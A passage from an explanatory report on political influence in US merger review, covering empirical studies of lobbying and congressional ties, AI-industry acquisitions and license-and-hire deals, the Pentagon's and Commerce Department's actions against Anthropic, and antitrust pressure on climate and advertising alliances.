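Woodward defended the role of political appointees in September 2026, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. The argument has force because staff lawyers can be wrong and voters cannot remove them. Roberts relied on the same idea in *Slaughter*, that officials should answer to the president and the president to the people.

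Every administration also sets its own enforcement priorities. Lyndon Johnson's Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, days before he left office, and Ronald Reagan's antitrust chief, William Baxter, dropped the case in 1982 because he thought it had no merit. Baxter was skeptical of many antitrust theories, and Reagan had chosen him partly for that reason. Voters could see the change and blame Reagan if they disliked it.

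Voters have a harder time holding a president accountable for a single settlement than for a general policy. Few will hear about a wireless networking merger, and they cannot punish a president for contacts that a company failed to disclose. The argument from democracy is therefore strong for general policies but weak for private exceptions to them.

An administration can set an enforcement priority in advance and apply it to all companies, regardless of their political connections. It might announce that it will accept licenses as a remedy in technology mergers, and then accept them from everyone. With favoritism, the outcome depends on which company is asking. Evidence that helps distinguish the two includes whether similar companies got similar terms, whether the officials who overruled the staff gave reasons based on competition, and whether the company disclosed its contacts with the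 government. The HPE settlement does badly on disclosure, and the department's stated preference for selling off businesses makes the small size of the sale harder to explain.

Pressure from inside the government does not always succeed. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its lawsuit against AT&T's telephone monopoly, arguing that a breakup would harm national security. William Baxter, who headed the department's Antitrust Division, refused, and President Reagan let him continue the case. AT&T agreed to the breakup in January 1982, on the same day that Baxter dropped the case against IBM.

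## What do studies find about political influence on merger outcomes?

Two well-known cases, the HPE settlement and the ITT affair, can't show how often politics changes merger decisions, so researchers have compared many deals to see whether companies with political ties fared better than similar companies without them. Several found that ties helped, though the gains were usually modest and often consisted of faster approval.

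### Members of Congress who oversee the agencies

The Judiciary Committees of the House and Senate oversee both antitrust agencies. Their members can hold hearings and recommend cuts to an agency's budget, so agency officials have reason to care what they think. *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) found that merging companies got more favorable reviews when their own members of Congress sat on those committees.

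An earlier draft, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao's *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), examines 1,013 mergers between publicly traded US companies from 1998 to 2010, all large enough to require a filing. It scores each review from 1 to 4.

| Score | Outcome | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early termination: the agency ends the waiting period ahead of time | 479 |
| 2 | Clearance without conditions, but not early | 480 |
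| 3 | Clearance with conditions, such as the sale of a business | 48 |
| 4 | The agency moves to block the deal | 6 |

The study measured a company's political strength by adding up the years its senators and representative had served on the two committees. Foot Locker, for example, had its headquarters in New York City. In 2007, Senator Charles Schumer had served nine years on the Senate committee and the local representative, Jerrold Nadler, had served eight on the House committee, so the company scored 17.

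The researchers then compared deals while holding constant factors such as the deal's size, the companies' market share and their industry. The effect appeared only in the 547 deals most likely to reduce competition, in which the two companies sold similar products or were closely linked as supplier and customer. In these deals, raising the acquirer's score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) made early termination 12.1% more likely. It also shortened the review by about six days, against an average of 139 days for all deals. A 50% chance of early termination would rise to about 56% if the 12.1% is a relative change, or to about 62% if it means percentage points. When the target had the influential representatives, early termination became 8.1% less likely and the review took almost four days longer.

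These effects are small and mostly concern the speed of clearance, since the agencies cleared 959 of the 1,013 deals without conditions. The agencies tried to block only six deals, so the study is weak evidence on whether connections can save a merger that the government would otherwise fight. The scale also scores all conditions alike. The HPE settlement would have scored 3, and so would a settlement that made HPE sell all of Juniper's competing business. Delays can still matter. The trade association ACT argues in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that long and unpredictable reviews harm small AI firms even when the agency approves the deal.

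Companies near powerful legislators might differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so they looked at what happened after a legislator left a judiciary committee. Of 54 departures, they kept the 25 least likely to be related to local business conditions: 23 moves to other committees and two cases of illness or death. They compared 252 mergers in the affected states and districts with 190 similar mergers elsewhere. Reviews of local companies' deals became slower and less favorable after a senior member left, but didn't change measurably after a junior member left. Companies also gained nothing from having representatives on other powerful committees without authority over antitrust.

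This is fairly good evidence that the committee seats themselves matter, because a general advantage of having powerful representatives would have shown up with the other committees too. But the result for senior members is based on only 12 departures, so a few unusual deals could have greatly affected it.

Mehta and colleagues also asked whether legislators were serving voters or the target's managers. Mergers often cost jobs at the target, so a legislator worried about voters might resist any takeover of a local company. One who was helping the managers would resist only hostile takeovers, which the target's board opposes. When the target was well represented, reviews of hostile bids took 13 days longer and reviews of friendly deals took 13 days less, which suggests that the legislators sided with the managers. But most takeovers are friendly, so with effects of this size, reviews of deals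 with well-represented targets should have been faster on average, and they were slower. The split between friendly and hostile deals is therefore weaker evidence than the overall result.

These findings don't show that any legislator contacted an official. An official may act without prompting to avoid awkward questions at the next hearing, and the researchers could not distinguish this from direct pressure. Their view of the consequences also changed. In the draft they allowed that political influence might benefit the public by reducing friction in reviews, but by 2020 they had concluded that politics "adversely interferes" with the agencies' independence on anticompetitive mergers. The draft provides stronger evidence of lost independence than of harm to consumers, because it doesn't examine how the mergers affected prices.

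### Companies that lobby

Companies choose whether to lobby, whereas committee seats depend largely on where a company has its headquarters. *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying* (Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang, 2018) studied 370 US mergers worth at least $100 million, announced between 2008 and 2014. It found that second requests were costly, which shows why an acquirer might pay for help. When an agency issued one, the acquirer's shares fell by 2.8% after adjusting for the wider market. Deals with a second request took an average of 237 days to complete, compared with 98 for other deals, and 19% of them failed, compared with 6%.

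The researchers then sorted the deals into five outcomes and examined how the likelihood of each changed as acquirers spent more on lobbying in the year before the announcement. They measured this for a spending increase of one standard deviation, which was 0.038% of the acquirer's market value, or $3.8 million for a company worth $10 billion.

| Outcome | Share of deals | Change with more lobbying |
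|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 37% | No clear change |
| The waiting period runs out and the deal proceeds | 38% | Up 3.8 points |
| The companies withdraw their filing, refile it and then get clearance | 8% | Up 3.0 points |
| Second request, but no complaint | 10% | Up 4.2 points |
| Second request, then a formal complaint | 6.5% | Less likely |

Companies refile to give the agency a second waiting period, hoping to avoid a second request. This doesn't always work. Green Mountain Coffee Roasters refiled in December 2009 while buying Diedrich Coffee, and the FTC issued a second request the next month.

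Fidrmuc and colleagues concluded that lobbying goes with more favorable reviews, but the pattern is mixed. The five probabilities add up to 100%, so the 11 points gained by the three middle outcomes came from the other two, complaints and early terminations. The government filed complaints against only 6.5% of the deals, so some of those points probably came from early terminations, the most favorable outcome. Companies that lobbied more may have faced fewer complaints but also received fewer quick approvals, as one would expect if they lobbied more for difficult deals.

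The paper acknowledges that a company may lobby because it expects a "rough ride" from regulators. To get around this, it uses what each acquirer spent on lobbying two to three years before the deal, when the acquirer was probably not planning it yet. Companies with a long record of lobbying were still less likely to face a complaint. The method is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company that has lobbied for years may also have more experienced antitrust lawyers.

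Another check provides stronger evidence that lobbying influences merger reviews. Review outcomes were related to lobbying of Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC, but not to lobbying of other agencies. However, lobbyists may succeed by giving officials accurate facts about a market, so a lower chance of a complaint does not prove politicization.

Investors seem to believe that lobbying helps acquirers. An acquirer's shares did 1.3 percentage points better on the announcement of a deal when it had disclosed one standard deviation more lobbying, and the benefit appeared only in deals that raised more antitrust concerns. This is evidence of what shareholders expected, and they could have been wrong.

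Mehta and colleagues found larger effects in hostile takeovers that were likely to reduce competition. An extra $198,000 of lobbying by the acquirer was associated with a review about 13 days shorter, and an extra $26,000 by the target with one about six days longer. A target's rivals can also lobby. *Acquisitions’ Competitive Threat and Antitrust Lobbying by Targets’ Rivals* (Testoni, Zhang and Shi, 2024) examines whether they try to sabotage a deal before it closes, which earlier research on rivals had neglected. If they do, a study of acquirers' spending alone could miss much of the political influence, because opposing campaigns can cancel each other out.

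### Older studies of the FTC

Economists looked for political influence at the FTC long before detailed lobbying data existed. Faith, Leavens and Tollison (1982), in *Antitrust Pork Barrel*, studied all kinds of antitrust cases the FTC brought between 1961 and 1979. The FTC was more likely to dismiss a complaint if the company came from the district or state of a legislator on one of its oversight committees, especially certain House subcommittees. But the researchers could not see the investigations the FTC never opened. If the complaints against these companies were weaker, the FTC would have dismissed more of them without any favoritism. Merger studies partly avoid the problem of unseen cases because companies must file all large deals.

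Weingast and Moran (1983) asked whether the FTC set its own policy or followed Congress, and found systematic congressional influence. In the late 1970s the FTC planned to ban advertisements for breakfast cereal during Saturday-morning cartoons. It dropped the plan after opponents of activist regulation replaced key members of the congressional committees that oversaw the agency. This is good evidence that Congress can change what the FTC does. But the plan concerned consumer protection rather than mergers, and dropping it changed general policy rather than favoring one company.

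*Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* (Coate, Higgins and McChesney, 1990) covers 70 deals from the 1980s that had received second requests, 27 of which the commissioners voted to challenge. As antitrust theory predicts, a challenge was more likely when a few companies dominated the market, when the remaining companies could collude more easily and when newcomers would find it hard to enter. When the FTC's lawyers and economists disagreed about a deal, the commissioners sided with the lawyers more often than not.

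Even after the researchers accounted for the facts of each merger, the FTC was also more likely to challenge a deal if *The Wall Street Journal* had published more articles about it or if congressional committees had called FTC officials to testify more often. Political pressure led to more challenges in this study, whereas acquirers' connections in Congress were later associated with easier reviews. The two findings are compatible because officials may respond to whoever is pressing them.

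Baer and Balto (1999), in *The Politics of Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, offered a simpler explanation for this result. They argued that a harmful merger is likely to attract reporters and congressional hearings anyway, so the same facts that persuaded the FTC could also have caused the attention. Both men had held senior posts in the FTC's competition bureau and were defending its record, but the objection is strong. They also pointed out that big cases usually have politicians on both sides. A researcher who looks only for pressure on the winning side will therefore nearly always find some. In the Microsoft case, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah reportedly supported the government, while Senator Slade Gorton of Washington, Microsoft's home state, supported the company.

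Later studies of the FTC found that both merit and politics affected its decisions. Coate and Kleit studied cases that the commissioners decided as judges after a full trial inside the agency, and found that institutional factors affected the rulings in addition to the merits. *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate, 2002) examined mergers that the FTC evaluated between 1983 and 2000. The results fit a model in which the president sets the agenda within limits that Congress will accept. A new administration could therefore change merger policy but did not always do so.

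### Foreign buyers in Europe

Governments elsewhere often intervene more openly. In *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2013), Serdar Dinc and Isil Erel collected data on how governments in the European Union reacted to large merger bids between 1997 and 2006. Governments preferred domestic owners to foreign ones, especially where far-right parties were strong and the government was weak. Their opposition affected whether bids succeeded and discouraged foreign companies from later bidding for other companies in the same country.

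This is stronger evidence than the American studies offer that politics can affect takeovers, because researchers could observe what each government did instead of inferring it from a committee seat. But it is only indirect evidence about antitrust review. The European Commission, not the national governments, reviews most of the largest mergers for their effects on competition, and governments have other ways to resist a foreign buyer, such as finding a domestic one.

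### How selection can create or hide an effect

Researchers see only the deals that companies propose, so they miss discouraged bidders like those in Europe. Companies also choose when to lobby. These choices can make useless political connections look valuable or effective lobbying look harmful.

Suppose the agencies quickly clear 90% of easy deals, which pose little threat to competition, and 40% of hard ones. In example A, lobbying works, and raises a hard deal's chance of quick clearance from 40% to 50%. Companies lobby mostly when they have a hard deal. In example B, political connections have no effect. Connected and unconnected companies each consider 50 easy and 50 hard deals, but the connected ones have better advisers, who talk them out of 40 of the hard deals before they file.

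| Example | Companies | Easy deals filed | Hard deals filed | Cleared quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lobbying works | Lobbied | 20 | 80 | 18 + 40 = 58 of 100 (58%) |
| A: lobbying works | Did not lobby | 80 | 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 of 100 (80%) |
| B: connections do nothing | Connected | 50 | 10 | 45 + 4 = 49 of 60 (82%) |
| B: connections do nothing | Unconnected | 50 | 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 of 100 (65%) |

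In example A, lobbying seems to lower the chance of quick clearance by 22 percentage points, although it actually helped. In example B, connections seem to raise the chance by 17 percentage points, although officials treated everyone alike. Researchers could avoid both mistakes by comparing deals of similar difficulty. But they have to judge difficulty from public information such as market shares, while the companies and the agencies can read internal documents.

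Connections could also have the opposite effect to the one in example B, by encouraging a company to propose a merger that others would think hopeless. Mehta and colleagues found that companies in states with powerful committee members were no more likely than others to merge, or to attempt the kinds of merger that raise competition concerns. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a count of deals doesn't measure how harmful each one was. The researchers also had to leave out companies that gave up during the review, and they acknowledge that some of these had probably learned in private that the agency was unlikely to approve.

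Clearance also doesn't prove that the agencies made a mistake. If connected companies get faster approval for harmless mergers, they gain an unfair advantage over other companies, but their customers lose little. Researchers could look for harm by comparing prices several years after the agencies cleared mergers by connected and unconnected companies. If officials had been lenient toward connected companies, prices should have risen more after those companies' mergers than after similar mergers by others.

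Court records also have a selection problem. Coate reviewed merger rulings from 1982 to 1992 and found that plaintiffs won about half the time, whether Republican or Democratic appointees dominated the panel. This is modest evidence that judges' politics mattered little in the cases they heard. It can't show whether politics affected which cases reached them, because the government decides which mergers to challenge and companies can settle or abandon the merger. If judges became harder to persuade, the agencies might bring only their strongest cases and still win half of them. Macher, Mayo and colleagues (2024) model this kind of response in challenges, settlements and court outcomes, so researchers don't have to judge the courts by win rates alone.

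### Does the evidence apply to 2025 and 2026?

Political ties probably help merging companies in antitrust review. For a typical large deal, they seem to shorten the review by several days or raise the chance of a better outcome by a few percentage points, though the effect may be larger when a takeover is hostile. There is moderately strong evidence that ties are correlated with better outcomes, weaker evidence that they cause them, and little evidence on whether they have allowed mergers that raised prices.

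Political influence probably still affects merger outcomes in the same direction, because companies have the same reasons to seek help and officials still depend on politicians, but the size of the effect may differ. The American studies mainly measured the influence of Congress, while the recent disputes concern the White House, senior Justice Department officials and the lobbyists who can reach them. A company with weak ties to the judiciary committees could now still have powerful support elsewhere. Since *Slaughter*, the president has also been able to fire FTC commissioners at will, whereas Coate's finding that Congress limits the president's agenda comes from years when the law still protected them.

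In February 2021 the agencies suspended early termination, as Edwards (2022) describes, and they did not resume it until 2025, so a study of the years in between would need another way to identify easy reviews. Lobbying records are also a poor guide to personal influence, because federal disclosure rules don't require companies to name the individual politicians they lobbied.

Large settlements like HPE's are also rare, so a statistical study might need many years of data to separate favoritism from ordinary differences between deals. Even if nothing else had changed, the older averages would be a poor guide to such cases, because a committee seat that speeds up routine reviews by six days is a very different kind of influence from an official taking over a case shortly before trial.

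Baer and Balto argued in 1999 that published guidelines protected the agencies from politics, because the press and the public would notice a decision that didn't fit the guidelines. Critics noticed the HPE settlement, but the judge approved it anyway. Published guidelines still make favoritism easier to detect, but they offer little protection if senior officials are willing to accept the criticism.

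## Would politically influenced merger review distort the AI market?

Officials can use merger review to favor a company only if its deals go through review, and some of the largest AI deals apparently have not. AI companies have combined through outright purchases, cloud companies' stakes in labs, and deals in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leading staff.

### Purchases and stakes

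On February 2, 2026, Elon Musk announced that his rocket company, SpaceX, would merge with his AI lab, xAI (now SpaceXAI). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026, *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*). Musk argued that powering enough data centers on Earth would burden communities and the environment.

Patel (2026) infers in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* that the merger's structure may have let it bypass federal review, though the companies have not confirmed this. Companies must normally report deals worth more than $133.9 million, but a person who already controls both companies need not file. A review would probably have found little to object to, since SpaceX did not sell a rival chatbot.

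Cloud companies have mostly bought stakes in labs instead of whole labs. The FTC spent a year studying three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion in total, and all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, according to the FTC's January 2025 announcement of its staff report. Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*. One FTC concern was circular spending, in which a lab spends an investor's money on that investor's cloud services.

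Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned in the agency's press release that such partnerships could create lock-in, deprive startups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. The study gathered facts and accused no one of breaking the law. The study's influence also depended on who ran the agency next. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, partly dissented from the report on January 17 (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025), and Trump made him chair three days later. By August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

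This uncertainty gives officials room for favoritism. The FTC could revive its questions about Amazon and Google, which back Anthropic, while leaving Microsoft alone. Outsiders would struggle to show that it had treated similar partnerships differently, because most of the evidence is confidential.

### License-and-hire deals

In a license-and-hire deal, often called an "acqui-hire", the buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders but leaves the company in place. Buyers once used such deals to rescue people and technology from failing startups, and now use them for multibillion-dollar transactions, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). A non-exclusive license leaves the startup free to license its technology to others, so the buyer can argue that it has acquired no company and has nothing to report.

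| Deal | Announced | Reported value | What the large company got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to its models and most of its staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not announced | A license and the co-founders |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Not announced | A license and the co-founders |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive license, two co-founders and research staff |
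| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | A non-exclusive license, the founder and other executives |

The dates and most of the values come from a February letter to the agencies from Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026). The letter put the Groq price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) put it at $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* says the gap may depend on whether the figure includes the cost of hiring Groq's staff, but nobody has established that. It also reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion in a similar deal with Poolside, an AI developer, and hired 109 of its staff.

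The agencies have looked into several of these deals under both parties. Under Biden, the FTC investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection and made an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept. Under Trump, the Justice Department has investigated Google's deal with Character.AI and Nvidia's deal with Groq. FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned against "creative deal structures" in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A day later, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to check whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

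A federal rule lets the agencies disregard any device companies use to avoid filing and judge the deal by its substance. Applying it to Groq would be difficult, because the startup continues to exist and can license its chips to others. The main penalty for failing to file is also small, a fine of a little over $50,000 a day. From the announcement on December 24 to the report of the investigation on September 9, the fine would total about $13 million, or less than 0.1% of the lower price. The government could also try to undo the deal, though The Next Web considers that unlikely.

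These deals can hurt customers even if politics plays no part. Scale AI, a company that labels training data, lost Google, its largest customer, after Meta bought 49% of it for more than $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Google and other customers no longer saw Scale as independent of Meta, their competitor. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but their talks ended after Nvidia's deal with Groq, according to a second Senate letter, by Warren and Blumenthal (2026). OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of computing capacity from Nvidia. But the Groq deal may also have given buyers a better chip sooner, since Nvidia announced a processor that used Groq's technology within three months.

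### What political access could be worth

Suppose an acquisition would be worth $2 billion to an AI company after the purchase price, and the company's lawyers think the deal has a 60% chance of clearance. The company then hires someone who can reach senior officials, and the chance rises to 75%.

- Without access: 60% × $2 billion = $1.2 billion
- With access: 75% × $2 billion = $1.5 billion
- Value of access: $300 million

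A rival without access that wants to make a similar purchase gets none of that $300 million. If access costs $20 million, research would have to return $15 per dollar to do as well, so the company would probably spend the money on access. If the rival then buys access too, the advantage disappears, but both companies keep paying for access.

Political access can also determine which company buys a startup. Suppose a well-connected company offers $2 billion, and a less connected rival offers $2.4 billion because it has a better use for the technology. If the first deal has a 75% chance of clearance and the second has a 60% chance, the offers are worth an average of $1.5 billion and $1.44 billion to the founders. They would accept the lower offer, and the technology would go to the company that valued it less. If the rival expected this, it might not bid at all, and the connected company could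 then offer even less.

An official could also seriously harm a disfavored company by delaying its deal without blocking it. Fidrmuc and colleagues found that deals with a second request took about 140 days longer, which is close to American models' whole lead over foreign ones. In that time, a startup could run short of money or lose engineers.

The 15-point gain is probably too high for a typical deal. The statistical studies found effects of a few percentage points, and a three-point gain in this example would be worth $60 million. The gain could be much larger when a senior official takes over a case.

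Companies can also avoid a political merger review through a license-and-hire deal. A buyer that expects hostile officials might license a startup's technology and hire its team, while a favored buyer purchases the whole company. This limits how much officials can distort the market through merger review, but their choice of which license-and-hire deals to investigate is harder to monitor. Companies don't have to report these deals, so outsiders have no complete list to compare with the few that the agencies investigate.

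### Documented influence and suspicion

The best-documented case close to the AI industry is HPE's purchase of Juniper and its AI networking software. There is much less evidence on deals by AI companies themselves.

Musk's deals are an obvious place to look for political influence. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, though the two fell out publicly the following year. In March 2026 the government cleared Tesla to exchange its investment in xAI for a small stake in SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). In June the FTC ended its review of Musk's proposed purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, an AI networking startup, early, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Clears Elon Musk’s Acquisition of AI Networking Startup Mesh* (2026).

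Neither clearance is good evidence of favoritism. Tesla was turning one minority stake into another, and nearly half of the large deals that Mehta and colleagues studied received early termination. Comparing Mesh with other networking startups that sought clearance in the same months would provide better evidence. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a less connected buyer had waited much longer for a similar deal.

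The Groq investigation points slightly the other way. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has met Trump many times, but the Justice Department still opened an inquiry soon after the deal and sent the company a formal request for information. His access could yet affect the result.

### Reasons to expect little distortion

If officials clear nearly every AI deal, lobbying can do little to improve one company's chances. If the deal in the example were already 98% likely to go through, access could add at most two percentage points, worth $40 million. Ryan Baasch, the White House economic official who said in March that concentration did not seem to be a problem, also told antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, as Bloomberg Law reported. This was White House pressure, but it was public and applied to the whole industry, so it is closer to an enforcement priority than to a favor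 for one company. General leniency could still let harmful mergers through, but it would not favor the best-connected buyer.

Merger reviews may also have become more lenient for reasons unrelated to politics. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes caution among staff at both agencies after experienced colleagues left. An inexperienced team may settle a hard case that an experienced team would have taken to trial, whoever the buyer is.

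But the agencies still challenge mergers. On November 13, 2026, the FTC and 13 states announced a lawsuit against Covetrus's $3.5 billion purchase of MWI Veterinary Supply (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). Companies reported 260 deals that month, up from 227 a year earlier. One lawsuit over veterinary supplies is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that companies can't assume clearance, so political access is still valuable to them.

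Competition among labs is a stronger reason to expect little harm. Baasch pointed out that the labs keep overtaking one another on benchmarks. A merger can also increase competition by helping a weaker lab, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes xAI's earlier results against OpenAI and Anthropic as mixed. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative that would remain after any merger between American labs. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that these models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025.

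This argument is much weaker for the chips that every lab needs. Warren and Blumenthal put Nvidia's share of high-end data center processors at roughly 90%. If officials let a favored chipmaker buy its few challengers, labs would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and all of their customers would be affected. Political influence over chip and cloud deals therefore matters more than influence over a merger between two labs.

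### Contracts and export controls

Officials have other powers over AI companies that work faster than merger review. In February 2026 a dispute broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which wanted limits on military use of its models because it feared they could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work.

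Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

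The California ruling is stronger evidence of political punishment than anything public about an AI merger, because a judge examined the government's reasons and rejected them. The Washington ruling weakens that evidence, though the two courts applied different rules. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

On June 12 the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone. Wingrove and Metz (2026) called the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Two weeks after the order, the government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on June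 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from the models such an order affects. Eighteen days of sales would be worth about $490 million, more than the $300 million that political access added in the merger example. The lab would lose less than that if customers moved to its other models, and more if they left for good. Officials can use merger review against a company only after it proposes an acquisition, but an export order can stop something it already sells. The government also usually has to persuade a judge to block a merger, whereas this order took effect without a judge's approval.

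The evidence that politics drove the export controls is mixed, and security concerns explain them at least as well as hostility toward Anthropic does. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests it was worried about powerful models more generally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the withdrawal of the controls to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

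The government still has leverage over Anthropic. In return for the government lifting the controls, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A lab in this position that also wanted to buy a startup would be asking the same administration for approval, and might avoid criticizing it during the review.

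## Could officials use antitrust law to block safety cooperation?

Officials can use antitrust law against companies even when no merger or acquisition is involved, including against competitors that cooperate for a social goal. In recent years federal and state officials have gone after carmakers, banks, investment managers and advertising companies over agreements about emissions, climate change and harmful online content. Several of the groups involved broke up before a judge decided whether they had done anything illegal.

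### Carmakers and emissions

In 2019 the Trump administration planned to freeze federal limits on emissions from new cars, while California wanted stricter ones. That July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a compromise with California's air regulator. They would cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of the new cars they sold nationwide by about 3.7% a year through the 2026 models. Trump attacked the companies on Twitter on August 21. A week later Delrahim, who was still head of the Antitrust Division, wrote to all four to open an inquiry.

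Delrahim's theory was that competitors may not agree on the quality of what they sell, even for a good reason. If four carmakers jointly choose a level of fuel efficiency, buyers who want a cheaper, less efficient car have fewer choices. The Justice Department had used a version of this theory in the 1969 smog case. The theory fitted the 2019 deal badly because the companies had made their commitments to a state regulator, and federal antitrust law generally leaves states free to regulate.

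John Elias, the career lawyer who also complained about the cannabis reviews, told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump's tweets. The division closed it in February 2020 without taking action, and the companies signed binding agreements with California that August. Mercedes-Benz had reportedly been preparing to join but did not sign. The inquiry may have deterred it, though Mercedes had other reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

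### Climate alliances

In April 2021, 43 banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, welcomed the wider coalition of financial companies to which the alliance belonged.

Republican state attorneys general saw the Net-Zero Banking Alliance as a possible agreement among competing lenders to restrict credit to oil, gas and coal companies. The banks could respond that each set its own targets and chose its own customers. In October 2022, 19 attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. All six left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025. The remaining members voted to end it, and it closed in October 2025 without any court having ruled on whether it was legal.

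The antitrust threat was only one reason for the banks to leave. Trump had just won the election, and Texas was reviewing whether several of the banks could keep underwriting its public bonds. A similar alliance of insurers provides better evidence of the threat's effect. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. Two months later, 23 attorneys general wrote to the members about possible violations, and more than half of the roughly 30 members soon left. That alliance closed in 2024, also without a ruling.

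One climate case did reach a judge. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage trillions of dollars for investors. The states alleged that the three companies together held large stakes in competing coal producers, including about 30% of Peabody Energy, and used those stakes and their membership of climate groups to press the producers to mine less. The states said this made coal scarcer and more expensive, so the producers earned more and electricity customers paid more. They brought claims under Section 1 and under the Clayton Act's ban on acquisitions that lessen competition.

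The investment managers denied coordinating, and coal producers had ordinary reasons to cut back, since cheap natural gas had taken many of their customers. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief supporting the states. That August, Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Texas v. BlackRock*. At that stage he had to assume that the facts the states alleged were true, so the ruling is modest evidence that their legal theory is sound but not that the companies colluded. Vanguard settled in early 2026 for $29.5 million.

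By the time Kernodle ruled, BlackRock and Vanguard had left the main climate group for investment managers, which had suspended its work in January 2025. *Texas v. BlackRock* should worry AI labs the most of these cases, because the states objected to an alleged cut in output. The states also had to infer an agreement from shareholdings, votes and meetings, which would be unnecessary in a lawsuit over a written agreement to pause.

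### Advertisers

The World Federation of Advertisers created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM wrote definitions of harmful content so that advertisers and platforms could use the same terms for what companies did not want their ads to appear beside. In July 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organizing boycotts of platforms and news outlets whose views its members disliked.

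On August 6, X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the federation and several advertisers. X argued that competing companies had agreed to withhold their advertising, which would be a group boycott. Two days later, the federation closed GARM, which had only two full-time staff, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case in March 2026, about 19 months after GARM closed.

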